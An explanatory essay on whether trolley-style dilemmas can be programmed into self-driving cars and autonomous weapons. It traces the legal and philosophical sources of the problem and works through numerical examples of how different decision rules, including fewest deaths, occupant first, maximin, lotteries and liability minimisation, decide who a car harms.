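# Programming Vehicles and Weapons to Choose Between Two Harms: Can Trolley-Style Dilemmas Be Encoded?

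## What is a trolley-style dilemma, and how could a machine face one?

A trolley-style dilemma is a choice in which every available action seriously harms someone, so the choice determines who is harmed. The name comes from a thought experiment in moral philosophy about a runaway tram, or trolley, that will kill five people unless somebody steers it towards one. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers now ask the same question about automated driving systems and autonomous weapons. An automated driving system is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, with no human driver, while the system is active. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Where a human driver would improvise, these machines follow a program that people wrote or trained months or years earlier.

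*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) gives an example that goes back to the transport researcher Noah Goodall. An automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus in the other lane swerves in front of it. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Both choices endanger the car's passenger, but braking also endangers the people on the bus.

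In a hypothetical weapons case, an automated gun guards a field hospital against drones, and an armed drone is approaching low over a busy street. If the gun fires, the wreck will fall on the street and probably kill two or three passers-by. If it doesn't fire, the drone will reach a ward with twenty patients.

Philosophers usually work with simpler cases than these two. Keeling defines a trolley case for automated vehicles as one in which the vehicle has two possible actions, the consequences of both are certain and affect at least two parties, and neither action satisfies everyone's interests. The bridge and hospital cases lack that certainty, because the bus may pull back into its lane and the drone may miss.

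### Where the thought experiment came from

Lawyers were using such cases half a century before philosophers made them famous, and one of the first was about a car. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, translates it from a 1915 article by the German jurist Josef Kohler. A driver can no longer stop in time but can still steer. People are straight ahead, to the right and to the left, and none can get away. Kohler asked whether the law may punish the driver for killing A if B or C would have died had the car gone straight on, and he answered "certainly not".

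Hans Welzel, a German criminal lawyer, moved the problem to a railway in 1951, though Karl Engisch had discussed a similar case in 1930. In Welzel's case, a freight car breaks loose on a mountain line and runs down towards a station where a passenger train is standing. A railway official sees it coming and switches it into a siding at the last minute. It kills three workers there, as the official foresaw.

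German law students still meet this official in their first criminal law lectures. Wörner sets out the standard solution in *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("The Switchman 4.0"). The official has killed three people. The statute on necessity would justify that only if the interest saved substantially outweighed the interest sacrificed, and on the prevailing view human lives cannot be weighed by number, even at fifty against three. A separate statute excuses people who break the law to rescue themselves or someone close to them, but the passengers are strangers. Courts and scholars have therefore recognised a further, unwritten excuse for someone in a tragic situation with no way out. The killing remains unlawful, but the official is not punished. Leaving the switch alone would have been lawful. Yet Kirchmair notes that Welzel, who devised the case, thought ethics required the official to throw it.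 Since the same act can be unlawful, excusable and, in Welzel's view, morally required, we can infer very little from a verdict about punishment about what anyone should program.

The tram dilemma entered philosophy through *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). The paper examines a doctrine, associated with Catholic moral teaching, that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even if it would be wrong to aim at that harm. Philippa Foot compares two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, with five workmen on one and one on the other, and anyone on the chosen track will die. In the second, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge produces a culprit for some crime, and the judge could frame and execute an innocent man. Both cases exchange one life for five, yet people say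 without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one workman, while most are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

A defender of double effect can explain the difference by saying that the driver merely foresees a death, while the judge needs one. Foot remarks that if the workman found a foothold at the side of the tunnel and survived, the driver would not jump down and kill him with a crowbar. But if the judge's victim proved hard to hang, the judge would have to kill him some other way.

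Foot granted that this was important in an uncertain world, but thought the verdicts were explained by a different distinction, between negative duties to refrain from injuring people and positive duties to aid them. The tram driver will injure someone on either track, so two negative duties conflict, and the driver should do the least injury possible. The judge has to choose between injuring one man and failing to help five. The duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them, so the judge cannot justify injuring the one man by the greater number saved.

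Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, named the puzzle "the trolley problem" in 1976, and her paper *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) gave the best-known objection to Foot's answer. In her version, the driver has fainted and a bystander is standing next to the switch. Throwing the switch would kill one person, while doing nothing would mean failing to save five. The bystander's negative duty not to kill therefore conflicts with a positive duty to rescue, as it did for the judge and would for a surgeon who could cut up one healthy patient to supply organs for five dying ones. Foot's account implies that the bystander should do nothing. Thomson felt that the bystander may turn the trolley, though perhaps is not morally required to.

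Thomson added a third scene to explain why the surgeon may not operate. In it, the only way to stop the trolley is to topple a very heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Everybody she asked said that this would be wrong. Her explanation was that the bystander at the switch makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and does so by means that do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. If the trolley somehow missed the lone workman, the bystander would have done him no wrong, whereas shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt.

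Thomson rejected the simpler explanation that the pusher uses the heavy man as a tool. She considered a variant in which the side track loops back, so that only the lone workman's body keeps the trolley from reaching the five. She still thought the bystander could turn the trolley, even though the rescue depends on hitting the workman.

Lillehammer, in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, reports that Thomson later denied that the bystander may throw the switch at all. In the same volume, William FitzPatrick argues that Thomson should not have changed her mind. Simkulet (2013), in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, repeats the philosopher Don Marquis's warning that we cannot trust our moral intuitions in strange cases, and finds the footbridge case very strange.

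None of these writers was trying to program anything. Kohler and Welzel asked whether a court may punish a particular person after the event. Foot and Thomson mostly took the verdicts as given and looked for a principle that would explain them. The "problem" in the academic sense therefore needs at least two cases, because the puzzle is why people judge them differently when the numbers are the same. Kirchmair treats this as a reason for caution, which seems right. The verdict in the bystander case is one of the puzzle's premises, not its solution, so it doesn't show that a car should always hit the smaller group.

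Still, the old cases distinguish a bystander from the driver of the runaway tram, a difference that a count of deaths leaves out. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car nearby can brake, letting the motorcyclist slide into the pedestrians and kill them, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but deflecting the skid. A program that only minimised deaths would ram the motorcyclist, but Keeling presumes that braking is permissible. The car is in roughly the bystander's position because the danger comes from elsewhere, and so is the hospital gun. A car whose own brakes have failed is in the tram driver's position. Whether this difference should matter is debatable, but a program can respond to it only if its inputs and scoring represent it.

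### How a machine picks an action

Nothing inside a car corresponds to the tram driver's moment of decision. The software runs through a cycle, many times a second.

The program uses measurements from cameras, radar and other instruments to estimate each object's rough size, distance and speed, and what it probably is, such as a bus. It then predicts where each object could be over the following seconds, often as several possibilities, each with a probability. Next, it generates candidate actions, which for a car are short paths with speeds along them. It rejects candidates that violate its constraints, such as a turn that the tyres cannot make, and scores the rest with a cost function, a formula that gives each possible action a number. The program sends the action with the lowest number to the brakes and steering, and a fraction of a second later the cycle starts again with new measurements.

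An autonomous weapon can work the same way. Its candidate actions might be to fire, wait or break off, and its constraints might include an area it must never fire into.

Keeling sets out the standard mathematical model of such a choice. There is a set of possible worlds, ω₁ to ωₙ, and the program does not know which of them is the actual one. In one world the bus keeps coming; in another it pulls back. A given action leads to some outcome xᵢ in each world ωᵢ. The program has a credence cr(ωᵢ), its probability that this world is the actual one, and a utility u(xᵢ), a number for how good the outcome would be. The best-known rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility:

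cr(ω₁)·u(x₁) + cr(ω₂)·u(x₂) + … + cr(ωₙ)·u(xₙ)

A cost function can do the same job with the sign reversed, so that the lowest total wins.

Working through the bridge case with invented numbers shows where moral judgments enter the decision. Suppose the program estimates a 60% chance that the bus keeps coming. If the car brakes and the bus keeps coming, expected deaths (the sum of everyone's probability of dying) are 0.3 in the car and 0.2 on the bus. If the bus pulls back, braking harms nobody. Swerving into the side of the bridge means 0.2 expected deaths, all in the car, whatever the bus does. Braking therefore means 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 expected deaths, compared with 0.20 for swerving, so the car swerves.

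If the cost function counts only the people inside the car, braking scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and swerving still scores 0.20, so the car brakes in front of the bus. The sensors, predictions and candidate actions are the same as before, and only one term has been dropped from the formula. A different prediction can also change the action. If everyone counts but the chance that the bus keeps coming is only 30%, braking scores 0.15, which is lower than the 0.20 for swerving, so the car brakes.

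A car's program may contain no line of code about whom to hit. The choice can result from the same calculations that keep the car in its lane, both in ordinary planners and in planners that explicitly weigh the risk to each road user.

A person wrote the cost function in this example, but a machine's behaviour can also come from data. In what Keeling calls the top-down approach, the machine follows explicit rules that could be stated in formal logic. In the bottom-up approach, a neural network (a large set of numbers adjusted by training on examples) produces the actions. A network trained on recordings of human driving will produce an action when the bus swerves, but its engineers may be unable to identify any rule that explains it. A car can also combine the two approaches, using networks to recognise and predict and a written formula to choose what to do.

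Keeling, following the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, takes the bottom-up approach to be standard, and concedes that this rules out an algorithm that takes in a trolley case and returns the permitted actions. Such an algorithm would also need facts that a car may not have, such as how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive. But Keeling thinks that moral principles can guide the design in another way. He borrows a distinction from utilitarian ethics between a criterion of rightness, which is whatever makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for deliberating. A utilitarian can believe that only the total of well-being makes actions right and still advise people to act out of gratitude or kindness, because people who constantly calculate do worse by that standard. In the same way, engineers and philosophers could use a criterion to assess what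 a trained car does, and change the design where it does badly, without the car applying the criterion on the road.

### What changes when the choice comes first

For as long as there have been cars, drivers have faced crashes in which every option causes harm. Kirchmair observes that societies have had to accept the outcomes as a kind of fate, because a driver's split-second reaction is hardly a decision. If a court reviews such a crash, it does so afterward, when the facts and the victims' identities are known. Whoever programs a car decides in advance, with time to think but without knowing who will be where.

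That difference matters legally because the unwritten excuse for Welzel's official depends on the distress of the moment. A programmer at a desk is not under that pressure, so the excuse does not extend to writing the official's behaviour into software. Wörner concludes that German criminal law can neither justify nor excuse a program that puts a car's occupants ahead of uninvolved people.

A driver's swerve is one person's reflex, but a programmed response is a standing policy, since the same software may run in every car of a model. Kirchmair also points out that even a freak situation is more likely to occur somewhere when millions of vehicles cover enormous distances.

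The break with the past is less sharp for weapons. Under the law of war, an attack that will kill civilians can already be lawful, as long as the number killed is proportionate to the military advantage. Commanders have to judge this before they attack. An autonomous weapon could move some or all of that judgement into software that runs after the last human decision.

### Three meanings of "encode"

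Whether anyone can encode a choice between two harms depends on what "encode" means. In the weakest sense, it means only that the machine produces some choice, which is very hard to avoid. Even if a car's designers never considered dilemmas, the car will still brake, swerve or carry on when the bus comes across, and each of those actions distributes the harm in some way.

A stronger sense requires that a person can state beforehand the machine's criterion, the standard by which it ranks its available actions. One such criterion is "Minimise expected deaths, counting everyone equally." A neural network trained on human driving may produce a choice every time and still fail this test, because nobody can say in advance what criterion it follows, or whether it follows one.

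The most demanding sense requires that the criterion can be morally justified. A rule that counts only the people inside the car is easy to state and program, and it works exactly as written when it compares 0.18 with 0.20 on the bridge. But engineering cannot determine whether anyone could defend that rule to the passengers on the bus.

Arguments that these choices cannot be programmed often switch between the three, and an argument that succeeds against one may not refute the others. A German government ethics commission declared in 2017 that genuine dilemmas cannot be clearly standardised, but it was not predicting that a car would freeze in front of the bus.

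## How does the criterion given to the machine decide who is harmed?

Removing one term from a cost function made the car on the bridge turn. If the car has one more way to crash, each of three criteria can lead to a different victim.

Suppose a car with one occupant is approaching a crossing and cannot stop in time. Three pedestrians are crossing against the light, a cyclist is riding lawfully on the left, and there is a wall on the right. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and each option leaves everybody else unharmed.

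| Option | Who is at risk | Chance of death for each | Expected deaths | Lowest survival chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake straight ahead | three pedestrians | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B: swerve left | one cyclist | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C: swerve right into the wall | the occupant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Fewest deaths, or the occupant first

A rule that minimises expected deaths picks C, so the occupant hits the wall. The obvious argument for the rule is that fewer people die. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for it from self-interest alone. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) sets out their argument and then attacks it. They argue that nobody knows what position they will occupy in a future crash, so everyone should assume an equal chance of occupying any of them. With a one-in-five chance of being each of the five people at this crossing, a person faces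 an 18% chance of death under A (0.9 ÷ 5), 14% under B and 10% under C. A selfish person who doesn't know their place will therefore want cars to choose C.

The economist John Harsanyi had already used this reasoning in the 1950s to argue about how a society should share its resources. If you have a 1/N chance of being each of N people, your expected utility equals the average utility, so the prudent choice is the one that makes the average highest.

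Hübner and White reply that the argument would also justify killing healthy people for their organs. The philosopher John Harris imagined a lottery in which everybody gets a number. Whenever two or more patients need organs, a computer draws a number, and doctors kill the healthy person who holds it and give the organs to the patients. The lottery improves everyone's odds of survival, so a selfish person should sign up, yet most of us think the doctors may not do it. The argument also gives no reason to treat a customer in a roadside café differently from a driver, because someone who doesn't know which position they will be in is as likely to be one as the other.

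A program that puts the occupant first needs only the occupant's risk, which is 0.5 under C and zero under A and B. This rules out C, the wall, and leaves A and B tied. If the engineers break ties by minimizing expected deaths, the car takes B and hits the cyclist, the only person outside the car who was obeying the rules. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* reports that Mercedes-Benz said its automated cars would protect their passengers first in a collision, and that this approach was heavily criticized.

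Strict priority is harsh because no risk to anyone outside the car can outweigh even the smallest risk to the occupant. Suppose the pedestrians had already got clear, braking carried a 0.001 risk for the occupant, and swerving left carried none. The car would still swerve left into the cyclist.

These choices depend on risk estimates, so a change in an estimate can change who is harmed even if nobody's moral views change. If the estimated risk to each pedestrian is halved to 0.15, option A falls to 0.45 expected deaths, below the 0.5 for the wall, and the fewest-deaths rule switches from C to A. The switch happens once the risk to each pedestrian drops below one in six. If the new estimate is wrong and the true risk is still 0.3, the program works as intended, but the car heads for three people at 0.9 expected deaths when the wall would have meant 0.5. The same mistake also changes the victim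 under the occupant-first rule, because A now beats B on the tie-break.

### The worst-off person

Derek Leben proposes a different rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The political philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who in it they would be. Rawls held that they would use maximin, which picks the arrangement that is best for the worst-off person. Leben applies maximin to chances of survival, and extends the method to other machines, such as search-and-rescue drones, in the book *Ethics for Robots*.

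The program estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then chooses the action whose lowest probability is highest. If two actions tie, the program removes the tied probabilities and compares the next lowest. If the actions are still tied after every comparison, it picks one at random.

At the crossing, the lowest survival chance for anyone is 0.7 under option A, and 0.3 and 0.5 under the other two. Because A has the highest minimum, the car chooses it and brakes into the pedestrians, even though this option has the most expected deaths. Harsanyi and Rawls both start with people who don't know their own position, but their criteria lead the car to harm different people.

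(Engineers also use the word for something else. The maximin term in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) minimises the greatest possible harm regardless of its probability. Since every option here could kill somebody, it would leave all three level.)

*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, applies Leben's procedure to a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car slows down but keeps going, each pedestrian has a 0.05 chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 0.01 chance. The procedure compares the lowest chance of survival under each action and picks the action where it is higher, so the car keeps going, with about 3.8 expected deaths instead of about one. If the two figures, which differ by four percentage points, are swapped, the car swerves.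 A rule that minimizes deaths would choose the wall in both cases.

Leben considers several objections. One is that survival chances leave out things that may matter, such as how many years of life each person has left. Leben answers that designers could add this, although the car would need health data on everyone in the road. Another is that maximin gives people an incentive to be fragile, since it protects whoever is most likely to die. At the crossing, the car avoids the cyclist because a collision would be so dangerous for a cyclist. Leben's reply, that such crashes are rare and precautions help the rest of the time, seems good enough.

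Leben's reply to the objection about extra deaths is weaker. The reply is that any moral rule will have counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. That may be so, but the point applies equally to every rule, so it gives no reason to prefer this one.

Keeling rejects the algorithm. One objection is that a car may lack the facts such a calculation needs, but this counts against the fewest-deaths rule at least as much. If the sensors miss two of the three pedestrians, the calculated expected deaths under option A fall to 0.3, and the fewest-deaths rule switches to A. The lowest survival chance under A is still 0.7, so the maximin choice doesn't change.

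A more specific objection is that Rawls was distributing "primary goods", the things people want whatever else they want, and a probability of survival is not obviously one of them, even if survival itself plausibly is. The people behind Leben's veil are therefore choosing between gambles, and how they should gamble is an open question.

Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls to continuity, an assumption about rational gambling. Continuity implies that a gamble between a good outcome and a bad one is worth taking over a guaranteed middling outcome if the chance of the bad one is small enough. Keeling uses a version of this assumption to argue against Leben.

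The crossing example shows why this is a problem. If there were 300 pedestrians on the road, each still with a 0.3 chance of death under A, a person behind the veil would almost certainly be a pedestrian. That person's chance of survival would be about 0.7 under A. Under C, they would be almost certain to survive, with only a 1-in-302 chance of being the occupant, who survives with probability 0.5. Maximin still selects A, even though the expected number of deaths under A is ninety. A Rawlsian could answer that the veil also hides the odds of being the occupant. But Leben justifies comparing the next-lowest figures on the grounds that people have an equal chance of being next in line, so Leben can't easily use that defence.

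The treatment of ties also has an odd result. If everyone in the earlier case of four pedestrians and one passenger has the same 0.05 chance of survival when harmed, deleting every 0.05 at once leaves only people who are safe, so the car draws lots between killing one and killing four. Leximin, the standard version of the procedure in economics, deletes tied figures one at a time. After one deletion from each option, a 0.05 remains under slowing down but not under swerving, so the car swerves and spares the four.

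### Moral distinctions inside the formula

The expected-utility formula from the bridge case can account for more than the number of deaths. If u, the value assigned to an outcome, is −1 for each death, the three options at the crossing score −0.9, −0.7 and −0.5, and C scores highest. But Keeling defines an outcome broadly enough to include the kind of act that produced it, so u can be lower when the car kills a pedestrian than when it allows one to die.

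Suppose the engineers set u at −2 for the death of anyone the car steers into danger. The scores become −0.9, −1.4 and −1.0, and the car takes A. Any penalty above 1.8 leads to the same choice.

They might instead care about fault, and count the death of someone crossing against the light as half a death. Option A then scores −0.45 and wins. That is the same number as before, when each pedestrian's risk was 0.15. An investigator who saw only the totals could not tell whether the engineers had discounted the pedestrians' lives or had expected more of them to survive. (A program that minimised its operator's legal liability would also need to know who broke the law, but for a different reason.)

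A car may be unable to judge who is at fault. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, imagines a gust of wind blowing two people off the pavement into the path of a car. They are as blameless as a pedestrian who managed to hold on. A program would have great difficulty distinguishing them from people who stepped out carelessly or were pushed.

### Steering into nobody

Keeling's case of a skidding motorcyclist shows the limits of expressing every consideration as a weight. Keeling uses it to challenge Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. On that view, the car must ram the rider to protect the crowd, which Keeling finds too demanding.

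Doubling the penalty for killing doesn't fix this. The rider's death would count as 2 and the deaths of three pedestrians as 3, so the car would still ram the rider. A larger penalty only raises the number of pedestrians needed for the car to do so. Anyone who thinks the car should brake however many people are on the pavement needs a constraint, which rules out an action before the options are scored.

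*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) includes such a constraint in its "deontological" algorithm, which keeps the car on its intended course whether or not a collision is unavoidable. The paper credits the idea to Immanuel Kant and compares the algorithm with one that steers towards the least severe injury. The deontological algorithm is a thin reading of Kant but an admirably clear program, and at the crossing it gives A.

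Lawlor defends a more careful version, in which a car in a dilemma should not swerve if doing so would put other people at risk. If "other people" includes the occupant, this version also gives A.

The main argument is about places where people are entitled to be safe. Seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One runs across in time and reaches the empty far lane. Five follow too late and are in the car's path. The seventh stays on the pavement. The car can hit the five, swerve right into the runner, or swerve left into the person who waited. The two swerves are equally good if only the number of casualties matters, yet driving onto the pavement seems much worse. Lawlor thinks this is because the pavement is a safe space, and extends the idea to the runner, who is also out of the car's way. If cars swerved to save the larger group, the five latecomers would in effect get the runner killed.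 The cyclist at the crossing could make the same complaint about the three pedestrians.

Hübner and White want the car to minimise harm among those already involved in the crash, with the constraint that it must not draw in anyone uninvolved. They offer two definitions of "uninvolved" and do not choose between them. The first covers people who would be unharmed if the car took no action. Read literally, it protects the occupant as well as the cyclist, so only A is left. The second covers people who can fairly expect to be safe where they are and have not accepted the risks of traffic, like the customer in the café. Everybody at the crossing has entered traffic, so the constraint protects none of them and the car minimises harm by choosing C. An engineer would have to choose a definition before writing any code, and in this case that choice determines who is harmed.

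It is also doubtful how far the verdict on the motorcyclist carries over, because the car at the crossing is in the tram driver's position, not the bystander's. Hübner and White admit that Foot might therefore want the car to injure as few people as possible, but they answer that the algorithm's designer is more like a bystander than a driver. That is hard to accept when the designer's own product is about to kill someone.

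Keeling suggests that car designers could learn from a principle of the philosopher Frances Kamm, which does not depend on whether the car swerves. Killing one person may be permissible if the same event kills them and saves a greater number, but not if killing them is only a means to saving the others. Turning away from the pedestrians both saves them and kills the cyclist or the occupant, so the principle does not rule out B or C. Ramming the motorcyclist is closer to pushing the heavy man off the footbridge, because the impact with the rider stops the skid. A program that applied Kamm's principle would need a model of causes as well as a list of who dies.

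### Drawing lots

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) show in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that requiring a car to treat everybody impartially is not enough to decide who is harmed. They call a choice impartial if personal characteristics such as age or sex have no influence on it. Saving the most lives meets that condition, and so do staying on course, choosing at random and always swerving right.

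Some of these rules work badly alone. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, a car will kill a mother and her child if it goes straight, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A rule of staying on course would kill both, and a rule of choosing randomly among the three options would sometimes kill both. A rule of saving the most lives requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine the direction. They suggest combining rules, so that the car excludes the option that kills both and then draws lots between the other two.

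John Taurek gave the best-known argument for drawing lots even when the numbers are unequal, in the 1977 essay *Should the Numbers Count?* Six people need a drug to survive. David needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether to save David or the five. He argued that each person would lose only their own life, so nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as David's. Adding up the losses, Taurek thought, treats people like valuable objects, where saving more is better. A coin toss gives everyone a 50% chance, which he thought showed each of them equal concern and respect.

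Derek Parfit, another philosopher, replied that equal respect is why the numbers matter, because if saving each person counts for one, saving five counts for more. Lawlor's earlier paper *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a position in between, arguing that tossing a coin has some moral value and may be right when the groups are close enough in size, but is not always right.

A machine can follow Taurek's proposal to choose at random more easily than a person can. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, point out that people are bad at choosing randomly without a device such as a coin, and may cheat when they have one. A program can draw lots and act on the result at once, and outsiders can check the code afterwards.

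At the crossing, the engineers would still have to decide what sort of lottery to hold. If each option gets a one-third chance, people face quite different risks of death: 10% for each pedestrian, about 17% for the occupant and about 23% for the cyclist. The philosopher Ben Bradley finds a more exact principle behind Taurek's coin, which is to give each person the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can have too. To satisfy it here, the car must choose A about 49% of the time, B about 21% and C about 30%, which gives everyone the same chance of dying, just under 15%.

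This lottery has about 0.74 expected deaths, compared with 0.5 for always hitting the wall, so equal chances add about a quarter of an expected death each time. Maximin's recommendation depends on whether a lottery counts as an action. Leben's algorithm draws lots only to break ties, but if the weighted lottery were an available action, maximin would favour it, because the lowest survival chance under it would be about 0.85, well above the 0.7 under A.

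### Leaving the case unprogrammed

Hübner and White observe that manufacturers may prefer to talk about how many crashes their cars will prevent and avoid arguments about who should survive the crashes that still happen. If manufacturers leave that question unsettled, the general design of the car's driving controls will determine how it reacts. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes the related point that a vehicle can respond to such a situation only if somebody has programmed or trained it to.

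If the software at the crossing contains nothing about dilemmas and only does ordinary emergency braking within the lane, the car takes A, as it would under the coded rule against changing course. The software might instead have a general routine for avoiding obstacles that penalizes hitting a wall more than hitting a bicycle, because walls do more damage to cars. In that case the car may well take B, even though nobody decided that cyclists should die in place of pedestrians.

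Even deliberate rules need a default for the cases they don't cover. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) proposes a first generation of rules that prefer injury to death, prefer property damage to injury, and give priority to protecting vulnerable road users. Where the rules conflict or don't cover the situation, the car should "brake and evade". At the crossing, with a cyclist on one side and a wall on the other, the car still has to evade in some direction. Leaving the case unprogrammed therefore still encodes a choice in the weakest sense, even if nobody could have said beforehand whom the car would harm.

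## What would a machine do if it minimised its operator's liability?

Whichever way the car at the crossing goes, somebody will probably sue. A company could therefore skip the moral argument and program the car to take whichever option will cost least in court. "Operator" here means whoever has to pay, which may be the company running the car, its manufacturer or an insurer. (Armies seldom pay damages for deaths in combat, and who answers for an autonomous weapon's choice is a dispute of its own.)

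To work out an option's expected legal cost, the program lists the injuries it might cause. For each injury it multiplies three numbers: the probability p that the injury happens, the damages D that a court would probably award for it, and the share s of those damages that the operator would have to bear. The total is

p₁·D₁·s₁ + p₂·D₂·s₂ + … + pₙ·Dₙ·sₙ

The formula includes s because victims who were partly to blame usually recover less in damages. Suppose every death costs $2 million, and a court would put 80% of the blame on pedestrians who crossed against the light and none on the cyclist or the occupant.

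| Option | Expected deaths | Award per death | Operator's share | Expected legal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake into the pedestrians | 0.9 | $2 million | 20% | $0.36 million |
| B: swerve into the cyclist | 0.7 | $2 million | 100% | $1.4 million |
| C: swerve into the wall | 0.5 | $2 million | 100% | $1.0 million |

Under the liability rule, the car brakes into the three pedestrians, whereas the fewest-deaths rule would pick the wall. The two rules disagree here only because of the fault shares. If the operator paid in full for everyone, the costs would be $1.8 million, $1.4 million and $1.0 million (the expected deaths multiplied by $2 million), and the car would hit the wall. Braking (option A) stays cheapest as long as the operator's share for the pedestrians is below about 56%.

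Whether 20% is realistic depends on where the crossing is. In about a dozen American states, including California and New York, a pedestrian who was 80% to blame can still collect 20% of the damages. In most of the others, someone who was mostly to blame collects nothing, so the operator would pay no compensation under option A.

### Cheap victims and expensive ones

Real awards also vary far more than the table assumes. *Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2005) reports that American courts had recently awarded between a few thousand dollars and tens of millions for a death.

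One reason is that killing someone can cost less than injuring them. A paralysed cyclist may need decades of care and can sue for its cost. If the cyclist dies, there is no further care to pay for, and the relatives can often recover little beyond their financial losses. In *It's a Wonderful Life*, McClurg calls this the "perverse pecuniary loss rule" and wants courts to compensate for the value of the lost life itself. Calfee (1993) noted that many American states then prohibited pain-and-suffering damages for wrongful death. Most states now let at least some relatives claim for lost companionship, which narrows the gap.

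The gap between damages for death and for injury is widest in places like England. If a careless driver kills a single adult with no dependants, the driver's insurer owes little more than funeral costs. The parents receive a bereavement award, a fixed sum that the government set at £15,120 in 2020, only if their child was a minor. A young person who survives with a severe spinal injury can receive more than £10 million. If the death costs £20,000 and the paralysis £10 million, a program that only minimised damages would kill 499 such people to avoid paralysing one. This calculation leaves out the risk of prison, however, and if a car killed people rather than leave them injured, its makers would soon face manslaughter charges.

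Earnings distort the choice less obviously, but almost everywhere, because lost income is usually a large part of what a family can claim. Suppose the cyclist is a retired teacher whose death would cost $400,000. Option B falls to $0.28 million and the car now swerves left. A camera can't detect income, but it can estimate age, and a fleet operator knows which neighbourhoods are poor. Damages for children are also low, since they earn nothing and support nobody. *Dead Children* (2011) argues that they should be higher, because people care more about children's lives than adults', so a system meant to deter accidents should, at first sight, award twice as much for a child.

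Some legislatures have partly addressed this. California no longer lets courts reduce lost-earnings awards because of the victim's race, ethnicity or gender, although occupation and age still count. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving rules out weighting lives by personal characteristics, so a German program couldn't lawfully use age even if doing so reduced the operator's liability.

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* points out that a car minimising cost would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, and the cheaper or safer of two cars. It would hit the cheaper car because the owner of a wrecked car recovers roughly what it was worth. It would hit the helmeted rider because a helmet makes survival likelier, and a car minimising deaths would do the same. Liability law could in principle reverse the cost-minimising car's choice by cutting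 the damages of riders who go without helmets. American road safety officials estimate that a helmet reduces a rider's risk of dying by about 37%, so the cut would have to be bigger than that. English courts have typically taken off about 15%, which leaves the helmeted rider as the cheaper person to hit.

### Casey's bad man

In *Amoral Machines* (2017), Bryan Casey, then a law student at Stanford, argues that companies will actually use something like this formula. He starts from an 1897 essay by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who suggested looking at the law as a "bad man" would if he were indifferent to ethics but wanted to avoid paying damages or going to jail. A company that maximises profit is a bad man in this sense. It has a reason to reduce the harms that courts will make it pay for, but that reason doesn't extend to other harms.

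In Casey's example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars. An automated car can hit them or swerve so hard that it overturns with its passenger inside. The choice is morally the same everywhere, but a car that minimised its company's liability would choose according to local law. Under strict liability, where the company pays no matter who was at fault, the car would swerve because one payout is cheaper than five. Where any negligence by the victims defeats their claim, it would carry straight on, because the company would owe the teenagers nothing but would have to compensate the passenger if the car overturned.

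The first half of the example seems right. The second is weaker than Casey suggests, because its estimate of zero liability is too low. Only four states and the District of Columbia still use that all-or-nothing defence, and the District has largely dropped it for pedestrians and cyclists. Where it survives, careless victims can often still recover damages if the defendant had the last clear chance to avoid hitting them, and the defence is generally unavailable to a defendant who caused the harm on purpose. The teenagers' lawyers would argue that a car which calculated the liability for hitting five people and kept going had the last clear chance to avoid them and did not take it.

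Casey also compares the robot's arithmetic with a test for negligence that another American judge, Learned Hand, set out in 1947. Under this test, a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of an accident times the loss it would cause. The test includes everybody's losses, whereas a profit-maximising company counts only its own. At the crossing, braking causes an expected loss of $1.8 million. The operator expects to pay $0.36 million of that, and the pedestrians' families bear the other $1.44 million.

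Casey welcomes this because voters can decide how the machines behave. If people dislike what the cars do, they can change what it costs. The crossing example partly supports this. A legislature that wanted cars to save the most lives could impose strict liability, fix the same award for every death and abolish the discount for careless victims. A liability-minimising car would then follow the fewest-deaths rule without any ethical rules in its code. But damages can still be outweighed by other damages, so a legislature that wanted cars never to drive onto a pavement would have to forbid it outright.

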